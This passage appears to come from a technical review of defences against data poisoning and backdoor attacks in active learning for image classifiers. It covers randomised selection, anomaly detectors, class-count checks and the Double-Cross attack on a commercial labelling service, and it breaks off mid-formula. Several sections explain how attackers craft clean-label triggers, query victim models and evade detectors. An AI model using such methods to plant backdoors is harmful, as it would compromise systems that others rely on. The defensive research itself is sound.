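Suppose that in each round the learner ranks only a random part of the pool, which includes each example with probability q. A poisoned example is then ranked at least once in R rounds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. For q = 0.1 and ten rounds, this is 65%, or about 33 of the 50 poisoned examples. In the first round, this design selects about as many poisoned examples as filling 95% of the places at random, but it chooses which examples to label much better, because the learner still takes the 100 most uncertain of about 1,000 candidates, whereas the 95% mixture picks 95 of its 100 examples at random.

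The learner keeps selecting poisoned examples because it draws new candidates each round. It can prevent this by drawing its candidates once and permanently ignoring the rest of the pool. If it keeps a fifth of the pool, it can select at most about ten poisoned examples, so about 1% of its 1,000 new labels are poisoned instead of 5%. However, it labels half of its candidates by the end, which leaves it little to choose from in the last rounds.

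The learner can also draw examples at random with probability proportional to their entropy, similar to the softer rule for streams that Settles describes. This limits a poisoned example's advantage, because entropy cannot exceed 2.30 nats with ten classes. If clean examples average 0.5, a poisoned example with maximum entropy is 4.6 times as likely to be drawn as a typical clean one. The figures in the table are based on this ratio.

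However, this rule works badly with an overconfident model. If clean examples have an average entropy of only 0.05, the ratio is 46, and the learner would select nearly all of the poison within ten rounds. The rule responds to the size of the scores as well as their order, so a change in training that raised the entropy of ordinary examples could reduce the selection of poison even if it left the ranking unchanged.

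An attacker gains little from knowing about either of these designs, provided the random draws stay unpredictable. When the learner selects from a random part of the pool, the attacker's obvious response is to add more poison, which makes it easier to notice. When scores only weight each point's chance of selection, the attacker can do no more than raise the scores of poisoned points to the maximum.

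### Combining several rules or models

A learner that chooses at random among selection rules is still vulnerable if the attacker can satisfy all of them. In their 2019 review, David Miller and colleagues describe this broader form of their defence. At each step, the learner randomly picks a criterion, which might select the example with the highest entropy, the most unusual example, a random example, or the one most likely to belong to a class of special interest. The review points out that operators often want to pursue several of these aims anyway, so they give up less by using the defence. The group's 2017 experiments did not include all four criteria. A rule that favours unusual examples could also select poisoned ones whose triggers make them look unusual.

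Switching among the three standard uncertainty measures offers much less protection. Of the three, only margin selection resisted Zhi and colleagues' poison fairly well. A learner that picks a measure at random for each batch has a one-in-nine chance of using margin in both of the first two rounds, and about a one-in-eighty chance of using it in all of the first four. An attacker who expected the switching could also craft examples to which the model assigns equal probability for every class. Such examples have the highest possible entropy, zero margin and the lowest possible confidence, so all three measures rank them first.

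Requiring several selection rules to agree on an example may be safer than switching between them at random. Random switching admits poison whenever the rule in use would select it, whereas agreement forces the attacker to satisfy every rule with the same example. Ren and colleagues removed the insecure-code poison from their fine-tuning data this way. The rules need to differ in kind for this to work. Entropy and least confidence would agree on most poisoned examples, while uncertainty and diversity should agree on fewer, though an attacker could try to satisfy both by making the poisoned examples varied. Strict agreement also discards clean examples that only one rule would select, so the learner may have to train on less informative ones.

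A committee of models is also promising, because Zhi and colleagues found that poison crafted on one model was selected no more often than chance by another. Suppose an attacker has copied one of five models and raised an image's entropy on that model to the maximum of 2.30, while the other four give it 0.5, the average for clean images. Its average entropy across the committee is 0.86, which is above that of a typical clean image but well below that of an image with high entropy on all five. An attacker who can read all five models, however, could tune the image to raise their average. The defence therefore depends on keeping some of the models private and on poison not transferring between models, for which the evidence is thin.

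David Miller and colleagues, writing about classifiers in general, suggested in 2017 that the uncompromised members of an ensemble may compensate for the compromised ones when the ensemble makes a decision. In active learning, committee members usually train on the same labels, so any poisoned data that gets selected reaches all of them. Such a committee can make poisoned data harder to select but offers little protection afterwards. Training each member on a separate part of the labels would limit the damage, but each member would then have less to learn from, which is a serious drawback when labels are already scarce.

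### A later test under poisoning

In *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021) compared random selection with their own method. Their method groups the pool into clusters and selects from each the examples farthest from any labelled example. It also trains on slightly altered copies of labelled images that the classifier gets wrong, which need no extra labels. The task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in a reduced version of CIFAR-10 with 3,000 training images.

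Each poisoned image looked like one class but had almost the same internal features as a particular test image of the other class, which the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. To get effective poison, the researchers kept only the 67 images that had already fooled the baseline model. The two learners reached similar accuracy under this attack, but the diversity-based learner needed about half as many labels.

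The similar accuracy of the two models is weak evidence of how well either resisted the attack. Lin and colleagues explain that a targeted attack of this kind is hard to detect because it leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged, so similar accuracy would be expected whether the attack succeeded or failed. They report overall accuracy instead of how often each model misclassified the targeted images, which would be more informative. They chose random selection as the baseline because they considered uncertainty sampling more vulnerable, but they did not run an uncertainty-based learner to test this.

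Their most striking result concerns dishonest labelling. One of eleven labellers always called aeroplanes frogs, and the others made honest mistakes 5% of the time. Accuracy under random selection stayed between 44% and 52%, even with all 3,000 images labelled, while the proposed method reached 89% with about a third of them. Such low accuracy under random selection is puzzling, because if the eleven shared the work equally, the dishonest one would mislabel only about 9% of the aeroplanes, which should not reduce a two-class model to guessing. The method's higher accuracy probably comes more from its label checks than from its selection rule. When accuracy on a protected set of examples falls, three other people relabel the latest batch and the learner discards any example on which they disagree.

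The contrast between 89% and 50%, which Mendez cites as evidence of a defence against backdoors in active learning, comes from the experiment with the dishonest labeller, not the one with poisoned images. Mendez also lists a selection rule that balances entropy against data density and improves robustness by up to 24.40%. That figure measures robustness to inputs altered at test time, so it is not evidence about poisoned training data.

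### What random selection costs in accuracy

How much randomness a learner can tolerate depends on how much it would gain from choosing its own examples. Without an attack, Lin and colleagues' random learner needed an average of 1,186 labels over 30 runs to reach 89% accuracy, while their method needed 572. Some of that saving probably came from the extra altered images rather than from better selection.

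Comparisons that change only the selection rule often show smaller differences. In one set of results in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random selection finished at 61.9% accuracy, least-confidence and margin selection at 63.4%, and BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and diverse, at 64.6%. Margin selection finished only 1.5 points ahead of random selection, but it had already reached 61.8% three-quarters of the way through. If every round added the same number of labels, random selection needed about a third more labels to reach about the same accuracy.

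The gap can be clearer on specialised tasks. *Smart Cuts* (2025), on finding security flaws in software, reports that DeepGini, an uncertainty score calculated from the squares of the class probabilities, clearly outperformed random selection. The same experiments give some support to defences that filter out difficult examples. DeepGini's selections improved at every labelling budget except 20% when they took account of which examples had stayed hard to learn during earlier training. The same filter might remove poison that the model can't learn, such as Müller and Böttinger's colliding images, although the experiments did not include an attacker.

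The choice of accuracy measure can also hide the accuracy lost through random selection. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) applies active learning to the design of a car-window seal, where the model predicts quantities instead of classes. With about 76,000 labels, the active learner explained 98.4% of the variance in the test data. Random selection was given up to 100,000 labels and peaked at 97.4%, with 60,000. Yet the random learner had the smaller average error, 0.050 against 0.063. Active learning had mainly reduced the large errors, which affect explained variance more than they affect average error. A defender who switched to random selection and checked only the average error would see an improvement and might miss that the largest errors had grown.

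In other cases, random selection does not reduce performance. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) tested several well-known methods for neural networks and found that none decisively beat entropy and some did not consistently beat random selection. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, cites a comparison of seven selection rules on long environmental recordings in which margin sampling never outperformed random selection, though the other six sometimes did. In another study it cites, uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection over much of the learning curve. Uncertainty sampling also works poorly when the model has seen only a few examples of each class, because its uncertainty estimates are then unreliable.

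This strengthens the case for choosing the first batch at random, since ignoring the model's uncertainty does the least harm at that stage. A defender can estimate how much accuracy would be lost through more random selection by comparing the existing selection rule with random selection on trusted data. This comparison needs more than one random run, because the biodiversity review reports that the accuracy of random selection differs by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. That difference is several times the advantage that uncertainty sampling had in the 2025 results.

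## Detection experiments and the screening of selected examples

Anomaly detection screens the examples and, unlike randomised selection, leaves the selection rule unchanged. *Defending active learning against adversarial inputs in automated document classification* (Pi, Lu and colleagues, 2016) proposed its own defence for active learning. The detection rates below come from ordinary training, where the defender has a complete labelled dataset, so they need some adjustment to apply to active learning.

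### Where a detector fits into the loop

A detector has to learn what normal data look like. The defender can fit it on older examples that someone has checked, on the pool, or on the selected batch. How early the detector can run depends on what it scores.

| What the detector scores | When it can first run | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as pixels or word counts | Before labelling | Examples unlike any known data |
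| Features inside the current model | Before labelling | Müller and Böttinger's colliding images, which form a single point |
| The input together with its label | After labelling | An example far from others of its class |
| Features or gradients inside a model trained on the new examples | After labelling and a trial round of training | Traces of a backdoor that the model has learned |
| The labels of the whole batch | After labelling | A surplus of one class |

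The defender must also decide what to do with a flagged example. Dropping it automatically is quick, but if the example was harmless and had already been labelled, the label is wasted. Sending it to a person takes time, and a reviewer who only checks the label will approve clean-label poison, because the label is correct. A useful review would also look at who supplied the example and whether the flagged examples share a pattern.

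### A filter based on distance

The simplest detectors discard examples that lie far from known data. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested several of them on two-class linear classifiers. Their attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, gave each poisoned example a label, and then moved it step by step in whatever direction raised the classifier's error most. Nothing in this procedure kept the example close to real data, so it tended to end up at the edge of the permitted range.

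The filter works as follows:

1. Someone checks a set of labelled examples, and the defender splits them by class.
2. For each checked example, the defender calculates an outlier score. In one version, this is the distance to the fifth-nearest checked example of the same class.
3. The defender sets a threshold for each class, for example at the 99th percentile, which 99% of the checked scores do not exceed.
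4. When a new labelled example arrives, the filter calculates its score against the checked examples of its class and discards it if the score is above the threshold.

The label matters because an ordinary picture of a seven is an outlier among ones. The table shows the test error with this version of the filter at the 99th percentile. The two tasks were recognising spam (the Spambase dataset) and telling ones from sevens in MNIST.

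| Task | Poison added, relative to the training set | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Spam | 20% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| Digits | 0% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Digits | 5% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| Digits | 20% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

On the spam task, the error was 11.4% at every level of poisoning, which suggests that the filter removed all the poison. On the digits, some poison probably got through. The filter did little harm to clean data at this threshold, but at the 90th percentile the error on clean digits rose to 4.4%.

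The filter worked less well against an attacker who gave wrong labels to real emails chosen at random. With 20% poison, filtering reduced the error on the spam task from 18.0% to 14.9%. This attack does less damage than the optimised one, but its examples lie closer to genuine data. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability.

Clean-label poison should be even harder for such a filter to detect. A photograph of a ship with a faint wave pattern and the label "ship" closely resembles real ship examples in both image and label. The filter would catch it only if the pattern changed the image by more than real ship photographs normally differ from one another.

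The filter may also need more trusted data than an active learner has at first. In both tasks, the researchers fitted the filter on as many checked examples as they used to train the classifier, 200 for spam and 800 for digits. An active learner could use the same trusted labels for both purposes, but Müller and Böttinger's learner started with only 20. On the ten-class image tasks, that is about two per class, so in most classes an example would have no fifth-nearest neighbour.

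### Detectors that inspect a trained model

Newer detectors let a model learn from the poisoned data, then look for traces of the poison inside the model. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, presented one such method. A backdoored model may classify both a real ship and a truck with a trigger as ships, but different internal features lead to that answer in each case.

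To measure this, the method calculates how the model's score for an image's label would change if each channel of a layer became slightly more active. The result is a vector g(x), the activation gradient. Its direction shows which features support the label. The method has five steps:

1. The defender trains a model on all the untrusted labelled data.
2. For each class, the defender takes a trusted image x₀ and measures the angle θ₀ between its gradient and that of every other image in the class. The image with the largest angle becomes a second reference point, x*, and the angle to its gradient is θ*.
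3. The spread of a class of n images is ρ = √[(1/n) Σ (cos θ₀ − cos θ*)²]. It is large when the gradients fall into two groups that point in different directions.
4. Classes whose spread is far above the median are treated as the attacker's targets.
5. Within a target class, each image gets the score s = (1 − cos θ*) / [(1 − cos θ*) + (1 − cos θ₀)]. The method removes images with s below 0.05, finds a new x* and repeats until the scores settle.

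For example, suppose an image has a cosine of 0.90 with the trusted image and 0.10 with x*. Its score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90, so the method keeps it. An image with cosines of 0.02 and 0.88 scores 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.88) = 0.02, so the method removes it.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with eight others, using ten trusted images per class. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned using SIG, the wave-shaped trigger that Zhi and colleagues also used.

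| Detector | What it examines | Poison caught | False alarms among clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Clusters in the internal features | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | Main directions of variation in the internal features | 0% | 1.6% |
| SCAn | Two-part statistical breakdown of the internal features | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| STRIP | Entropy of predictions on altered copies of the image | 99.4% | 9.7% |
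| ABL | How fast the training loss falls | 90.8% | 5.8% |
| Activation gradients | Direction of the gradients | 100% | 0.04% |

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the activation-gradient method detected an average of 96.7% of the poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. When only 0.5% of the data was poisoned, it still detected about 90% of the poisoned examples under most attacks, while activation clustering and SCAn detected almost none.

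STRIP flags images whose predictions stay confident when the images are altered, which is typical of a trigger that the model has already learned. An active learner selects poisoned images because the model is unsure about them, so before the model trains on them, STRIP would probably not distinguish them from ordinary difficult images.

The test closest in size to active learning used 3,760 photographs of textures in 47 classes. On average, the method caught 99.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the clean ones. However, it removes images only from classes it identifies as targets, so its false alarms all fall in those classes. Against BadNets, an attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, the false-alarm rate was 1.6%, or about 54 clean images. Each class has about 80 training images, so if the method identified the right class, it discarded roughly two-thirds of that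 class's clean images. An active learner could lose most of its labels for a class in this way.

The researchers also designed attacks against their own method. The more successful one blended a weak trigger into correctly labelled images to bring the gradients of poisoned and clean images closer together. The standard detector missed all of this poison, even when the trigger was strong enough for the attack to succeed 88% of the time. A version that used the 200 most distant images as reference points, instead of one, caught almost all of it, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. When a weaker trigger reduced attack success to 51%, this version still caught nearly all the poison, but its false alarm rate rose to 11%, which is about as many clean images as a CIFAR-10 class contains. The researchers did not test an attack designed against the improved version.

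A defender without any trusted images could use *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which also starts with a model trained on the whole untrusted dataset. For each image, FLARE records the most abnormal activation in every feature map of every hidden layer. It then compresses these values, groups the images by density and splits the dataset into two clusters. It treats the cluster that holds together over a wider range of densities as poisoned, because images with the same trigger tend to be more alike than clean images. FLARE may leave out the last few layers, where clean images separate by class and could form tight clusters.

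On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, FLARE caught more than 95% of the poisoned examples in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the other, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.27%. Even in the worst case, attack success fell from 76% to 2% after retraining, so a detector does not always have to find every poisoned example. On clean data, FLARE flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs.

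The clean-label result is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, exactly the size of one class. If that rate also applied to the clean-label attack, every image of the target class carried the trigger, and FLARE removed the whole class. The retrained model's accuracy supports this reading. It scored 84.6%, compared with 94.2% for a model trained on clean data, and a model that got every image of one of the ten classes wrong would lose about that much. Removing the class would also explain the attack success rate of zero, because a model with no training images of a class will hardly ever predict it. However, Hou and colleagues report similar detection rates at lower levels of poisoning, down to 2%.

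FLARE also depends on a threshold for how tightly the clean images must cluster. Settings from 0.01 to 0.03 worked well against all five attacks tested, but at 0.04 the false-alarm rate for the clean-label attack rose from zero to 34%. A defender who does not know which examples are poisoned would find it hard to notice this failure.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against an adaptive attack, Ada-Patch, which adds correctly labelled images containing the trigger to make poisoned and clean data harder to distinguish. FLARE detected 92.1% of the poisoned samples, with a false alarm rate of 1.05%. However, Ada-Patch targets any detector that relies on poisoned and clean data having separate features, and an attack designed around FLARE's clustering steps might evade it more often.

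Results for the same detector can also differ a lot between studies. Activation clustering caught 99.5% of the BadNets poison in Hou and colleagues' experiments and none of it in Yuan and colleagues', although both used similar networks and CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. A published detection rate is therefore only a rough guide to how a detector will perform in another system.

TellTale, a third recent detector, also works without trusted data. According to the abstract in Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2026), it identified at least 95.5% of poisoned examples in all tests, which covered images, audio and text. Like the other two, it works on data already used to train a model.

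An active learner in its first rounds has no such dataset. It could train a trial copy of the model on each new batch, inspect the copy, remove the flagged examples and train the real model on the rest. This would require at least two training runs per round. The real model would have to start from the weights before the trial, because removing the examples would not remove a backdoor that the trial copy had already learned. With only a few hundred labels, the trial copy may learn the backdoor too weakly for the inspection to detect it reliably.

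### What filtering costs without an attacker

Experiments with irrelevant images in the pool show how filters behave inside an active learner. Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2024), in *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, trained a classifier to recognise 25 dog breeds while the pool also contained images from 700 other categories. The learner selected 500 images per round for labelling, and labellers marked the irrelevant ones as outliers. The model learned "outlier" as an extra class, and the filter excluded any image that the combined predictions of five networks placed in that class.

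When 80% of the pool was irrelevant, filtering greatly improved both random and entropy selection. It made almost no difference to a rule that picked the images on which the five networks disagreed most. That rule already avoided many of the outliers, and the filter was least reliable on the images with the most disagreement, where it removed about as many dogs as outliers.

Selecting fewer outliers did not always improve results. The method that selected the highest share of dogs performed poorly when the pool had few outliers, because its selections were too similar to each other. In semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *IOMatch* that an unreliable outlier detector can do more harm than the outliers, because it excludes valuable data.

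Filtering poison is likely to be harder than filtering irrelevant images. The filter in the dog experiment improved over time because labellers marked which images were outliers. A labeller who sees a clean-label poisoned image gives it the correct class, so the filter receives no examples marked as poison.

### How selection changes the odds

An attack that successfully steers selection makes its poison easier to find, because it concentrates the poison in a small batch. Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean examples. Suppose the first batch of 100 contains 45 poisoned examples, as it did for the entropy learner in the experiments by Zhi and colleagues. The last row uses a higher false-alarm rate of 20%, because the clean examples in a selected batch are unusual too. The detector's error rates are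 all invented.

| What the detector screens | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, 5% false alarms | 45 of 50 | 497.5 of 9,950 | 8% |
| First batch, 5% false alarms | 40.5 of 45 | 2.75 of 55 | 94% |
| First batch, 20% false alarms | 40.5 of 45 | 11 of 55 | 79% |

A reviewer would have to check about twelve flagged examples from the pool to find each poisoned one. In the batch, most flagged examples would be poisoned, even with the higher false-alarm rate.

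The detector's low precision in the pool matters less if it drops examples automatically. The defender would lose 5% of the clean pool but waste no labelling effort, and unlabelled examples are usually plentiful. The loss would be serious only if the discarded examples were the most useful ones for training.

In either case, about five poisoned examples get through. That is about 0.5% of a 1,000-label budget, the same share as under random selection, and the learner can still choose its examples by uncertainty. On SVHN, however, Zhi and colleagues' attack succeeded more than half the time with that share, so catching 90% of the poison may not protect the learner.

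The figures of 94% and 79% also apply only when the batch is under attack. If one batch in a hundred is attacked, the detector flags about 498 clean examples across the hundred batches at the lower false-alarm rate and 1,991 at the higher one. Poison then makes up only 7.5% or 2% of the flagged examples. A defender who dropped every flagged example would lose 5 to 20 labels from each clean batch.

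The defender would do better to count the flagged examples in each batch before removing any. At a 5% false alarm rate, a clean batch has about 5 flagged examples, give or take 2, while the attacked batch has about 43. At 20%, a clean batch has about 20, give or take 4, and the attacked batch has 51 or 52. If false alarms are roughly independent, the difference is large enough for the defender to tell that something is wrong with the batch. The defender could then remove flagged examples only from suspicious batches.

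### What to compare the batch with

The calculation assumes a 90% detection rate, which a detector may not achieve on such a batch. A detector fitted to the batch itself cannot treat the poisoned examples as rare, because they make up 45% of it. The problem is worse within the target class, which would contain 45 poisoned images and only five or six clean ones. Activation clustering normally treats the smaller of two clusters as poisoned, so here it might remove the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

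Adding the batch to earlier data makes the poison rarer, but perhaps too rare. With 1,000 earlier labels, the 45 poisoned images would make up about 4% of the data, within the range that Yuan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues tested. With 50,000 earlier labels, they would make up 0.09%, well below the lowest rate in either study.

Some detectors can work even when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. FLARE flags the tighter cluster, whatever its size, and the activation-gradient method compares each image with a trusted one. In the texture experiment, most attacks put about 376 poisoned images into a class with about 80 clean ones, and the activation-gradient method found nearly all the poisoned images.

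A detector that relies on trusted data can mistake new clean data for poison, because new clean data may also differ from the trusted data. For example, a distance filter fitted on undistorted images would probably have flagged many clean images in Zhi and colleagues' distorted pool along with the poison.

One way round this is to choose the first batch at random and use it as the reference. If 0.5% of the pool is poisoned, a random batch of 100 contains 0.5 poisoned images on average and has about a 60% chance of containing none. With ten classes of equal size, it provides about ten images per class, as many as Yuan and colleagues used. Their method may need fewer, since a single trusted image per class was enough to catch over 90% of the poison in many attacks. It also kept a high detection rate when the trusted images came from a different dataset with the same ten classes, so the reference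 does not have to match the new data exactly. Nobody has tested this in active learning, where clean images chosen for uncertainty could still look unusual compared with a random sample.

### Counting the labels

Clean-label poison for a single target class gives a batch a surplus of one label, which a defender can spot without a model or trusted images. With ten equally common classes, a clean batch of 100 has an average of ten labels per class, with a standard deviation of 3. An alarm set at more than 20 labels of any one class would easily catch the batch with 45 poisoned images, and would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of clean batches.

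Uncertainty sampling also favours difficult classes, so the defender should compare each batch's class counts with those of earlier batches from the same learner instead of expecting equal numbers. After an alarm, the defender can keep the over-represented class out of training while someone checks where its examples came from.

An attacker could avoid the alarm by getting only five poisoned images into each batch. The target class would then have 14 or 15 labels per batch, which is not suspicious. After ten rounds, however, it would have about 145 labels, while the defender would expect 100 with a standard deviation of 9.5. A running total would detect a slow attack that checking each batch separately would miss, as long as the defender knows the usual share of each class fairly accurately.

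An attacker can also hide the surplus by adding difficult but harmless images of other classes. These decoys take up places in the batch, so they also limit how much poison the learner selects at once. An attacker who doesn't care which class the model predicts, or who wants only to ruin its accuracy, can avoid the check entirely by spreading the poison over all the classes. An attacker with a single target, though, has to spread the poison over several rounds to avoid triggering the alarm. That may weaken the attack, because in Zhi and colleagues' experiments the learner selected almost no more poison once the model had retrained.

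## A test on a commercial labelling service

In most experiments on poisoned active learning, researchers take the correct labels from a standard dataset, so nobody looks at the poisoned images. In the Double-Cross study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues first simulated their attack on three image datasets. They then had paid workers label some of the poisoned images through Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform.

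### An attacker outside the system

The attacker in this study is an outsider who can query the victim's model and submit unlabelled images. The study's example is a filter for offensive adverts. An attacker uploads harmless adverts that carry a faint pattern, and reviewers correctly mark them as acceptable. After retraining, the filter accepts offensive adverts with the same pattern.

The attacker sees the model's confidence scores in the easier version of the attack and only its predicted classes in the harder one. The simulated learner processed a stream of images and requested a label for each one with a margin below 0.3.

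Poison lost its advantage when Zhi and colleagues built it on a different model from the victim's. The Double-Cross attacker avoids this problem by querying the victim's own model. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore does little to protect it if it answers strangers' queries. However, the attack used up to about 520,000 queries, which a provider might notice or block. It could use fewer, but that tended to make the pattern easier to see.

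### Results in simulation

| Dataset | What the attacker saw | Attack success rate | Triggered images used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Scores or predicted classes | Over 90% at best | 778 among about 1.2 million, in one test |
| CIFAR-10 | Predicted classes only | 67.7% on average | 28 per training pass, with 5,000 clean images of the target class |
| SVHN | Predicted classes only | 48.1% on average | 283 per training pass, with about 7,300 clean images of the target class |

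Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN cover all ten classes after 50 training passes, with new triggered images in each pass. They use the trigger strength that worked best for each class, which makes the attack look more effective. But the researchers tuned the other settings on only one CIFAR-10 class, so an attacker who tuned them more thoroughly might do better.

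On ImageNet, the triggered images made up less than 0.1% of the training data, but they were more conspicuous than that figure suggests because they all belonged to one class. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 images on average, so after adding 778, more than a third of the class would be poisoned. A defender who counted new labels by class would probably notice. The 28 images per pass on CIFAR-10 would be much harder to spot.

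The attack also worked when the researchers spread the poison over more than one pass. On ImageNet, 256 triggered images in each of two passes produced a higher success rate than 512 in a single pass. In the experiments by Zhi and colleagues, however, the learner selected almost no further poison after the first retraining. Slow poisoning is therefore not necessarily weak against a stream-based learner.

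Network size made no clear difference to the success rate. Across four networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 64% to 82%, and the deepest network had the second-highest rate.

### What the SageMaker run tested

In June 2020, the researchers set up their own ImageNet model in SageMaker, so the attack could not affect other customers. Amazon supplied the labellers and the default selection rule, but not the model. Under this rule, SageMaker sent an image to a person if its margin was below 0.5, and every triggered image met this condition.

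That result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had made the images for the same model and a stricter threshold of 0.3, and any margin below 0.3 also falls below 0.5. The run shows that the default rule was permissive, but not that the attack would work on an unfamiliar model.

For the labelling test, the researchers prepared two sets of 500 images, one for each version of the attack. Each set contained 100 images from each of five classes. The two bird classes contained only clean images. In each of the other three classes (recreational vehicles, Rottweilers and crayfish), 35 images carried a trigger. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each image as one of the five classes or "unsure". All 3,000 answers arrived in less than an hour.

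Of the 210 triggered images, 206 (98.1%) received the label the attacker wanted, and workers labelled 783 of the 790 clean images (99.1%) correctly. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. The other four triggered images were all crayfish that ended up as "unsure", and no triggered image received a wrong class.

The researchers did not retrain the model on these labels. They reasoned that the attack would work as it had in simulation, since the images had passed selection and received the labels the attacker needed. The commercial test therefore covers only selection and labelling, and the evidence that the backdoor works comes from the simulations.

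### Human labellers as detectors

The workers were asked to name the object in each image, so the 98.1% figure does not measure how well people detect poison. For a clean-label image, the correct name is also the one the attacker wants. A worker who noticed a strange pattern on a Rottweiler could only choose "unsure" or give the correct answer. SageMaker's guidelines did not tell customers to warn workers about malicious images, so the researchers didn't either, to keep the test realistic.

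Labelling services can also hide a worker's doubts. AWS's *Enhanced data labeling* explains that Ground Truth, SageMaker's labelling tool, combines several workers' answers into one label. This makes the labels more accurate, but a single "unsure" may be lost. A defender who wants to use labellers to detect poisoning should keep the individual answers and ask separately whether the image looks altered.

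People do better when they are asked whether a picture is genuine. *WaNet* (2021), which introduced a subtle type of trigger, asked 40 people this about pictures of traffic signs, half of which carried a trigger. With older triggers, at most 7.7% of the answers were wrong. With the subtler one, 28% were wrong overall. Participants missed 38.6% of the triggered pictures, which implies that they wrongly flagged about 17% of the clean ones.

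At those rates, reviewers would flag about 37 images in a batch of 100 with about 45 poisoned, and about 17 in a clean batch. The first batch selected by the entropy learner in the experiments by Zhi and colleagues had about that many poisoned images. The number of flagged images could reveal an attack even though many individual judgements would be wrong. But real reviewers would probably be less alert, because they would rarely see poisoned images.

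More recent triggers are harder to see. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 20 participants who had been briefed on what to look for did no better than chance. The images came from a generative model, and the flaws such models leave can help to hide a trigger. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) describes a study of 330 people who also knew they were looking for altered images. They almost always missed the faintest alterations but caught stronger ones fairly often. Those alterations were meant to fool a model that was already trained, so the study is only indirect evidence about poisoned training data.

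Human review may still limit how strong a trigger an attacker can use. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that triggers worked best when they were clearly visible, but described inspecting even a fraction of a large dataset by hand as impractical. Active learning largely avoids this problem because a person already looks at every image selected for labelling.

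Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues considered teaching labellers to recognise triggers. One of their own patterns was visible when they zoomed in. They note, however, that such patterns are hard to describe and that an attacker can change them. Asking labellers whether anything looks odd would require no description, but would probably produce more false alarms.

### Labelling services in 2026

Ground Truth now gives the learner some protection at the start. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, an automated job works as follows:

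1. Human workers label a random sample of the data.
2. The service trains a model on part of this sample and uses the rest to set a confidence threshold. For image and text classification, it expects labels above the threshold to match human labels at least 95% of the time.
3. The model labels the examples above the threshold, and the service sends low-confidence examples to people.
4. The service updates the model with the new human labels and repeats the process until it has labelled everything or reached a limit such as the budget.

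The random first sample makes it harder to tune poison in advance, because a new job has no trained model for the attacker to study. Customers lose this advantage if they start from an earlier job's model.

The weak point is the data the model labels itself, which no person has to see. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues noted in 2020 that SageMaker also retrained on these labels, and warned that this could allow a different kind of attack, which they did not test. AWS now says it updates the model with human labels only, but the finished dataset still includes the model's labels. The accuracy target does not guard against backdoors, because it allows one error in twenty and a backdoor can work with a much smaller share of poisoned data.

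Nobody can now repeat the 2020 test with the same workforce. Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 (AWS, *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*), and Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Existing Ground Truth customers can still use outside vendors or their own staff. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies that recruit people to help train AI models.

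Even before the closure, many of the workers' answers came from AI. LeMagIT's *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by researchers in Lausanne that AI had generated 33% to 46% of the results from the platform. It also cites Canadian researchers who suggested in 2025 that 33% to 56% of accounts were puppet accounts that people used to take on more work. If one person controls several accounts, three answers to the same image may not be independent.

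The 98.1% figure cannot be applied to AI labellers, because a pattern too faint to affect a person's answer can change a model's. The AI might then mislabel a poisoned image, which could spoil a clean-label attack. But an attacker who could predict the AI's mistakes might obtain false labels without bribing or deceiving anyone, and would no longer be limited to images of the target class.

### Adversarially robust training

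Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested one defence, adversarially robust training. It teaches a model to give the same answer when someone slightly alters an image. At each step, the training procedure searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered image with its correct label. In symbols, it chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of

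max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all alterations δ with size at most ε,

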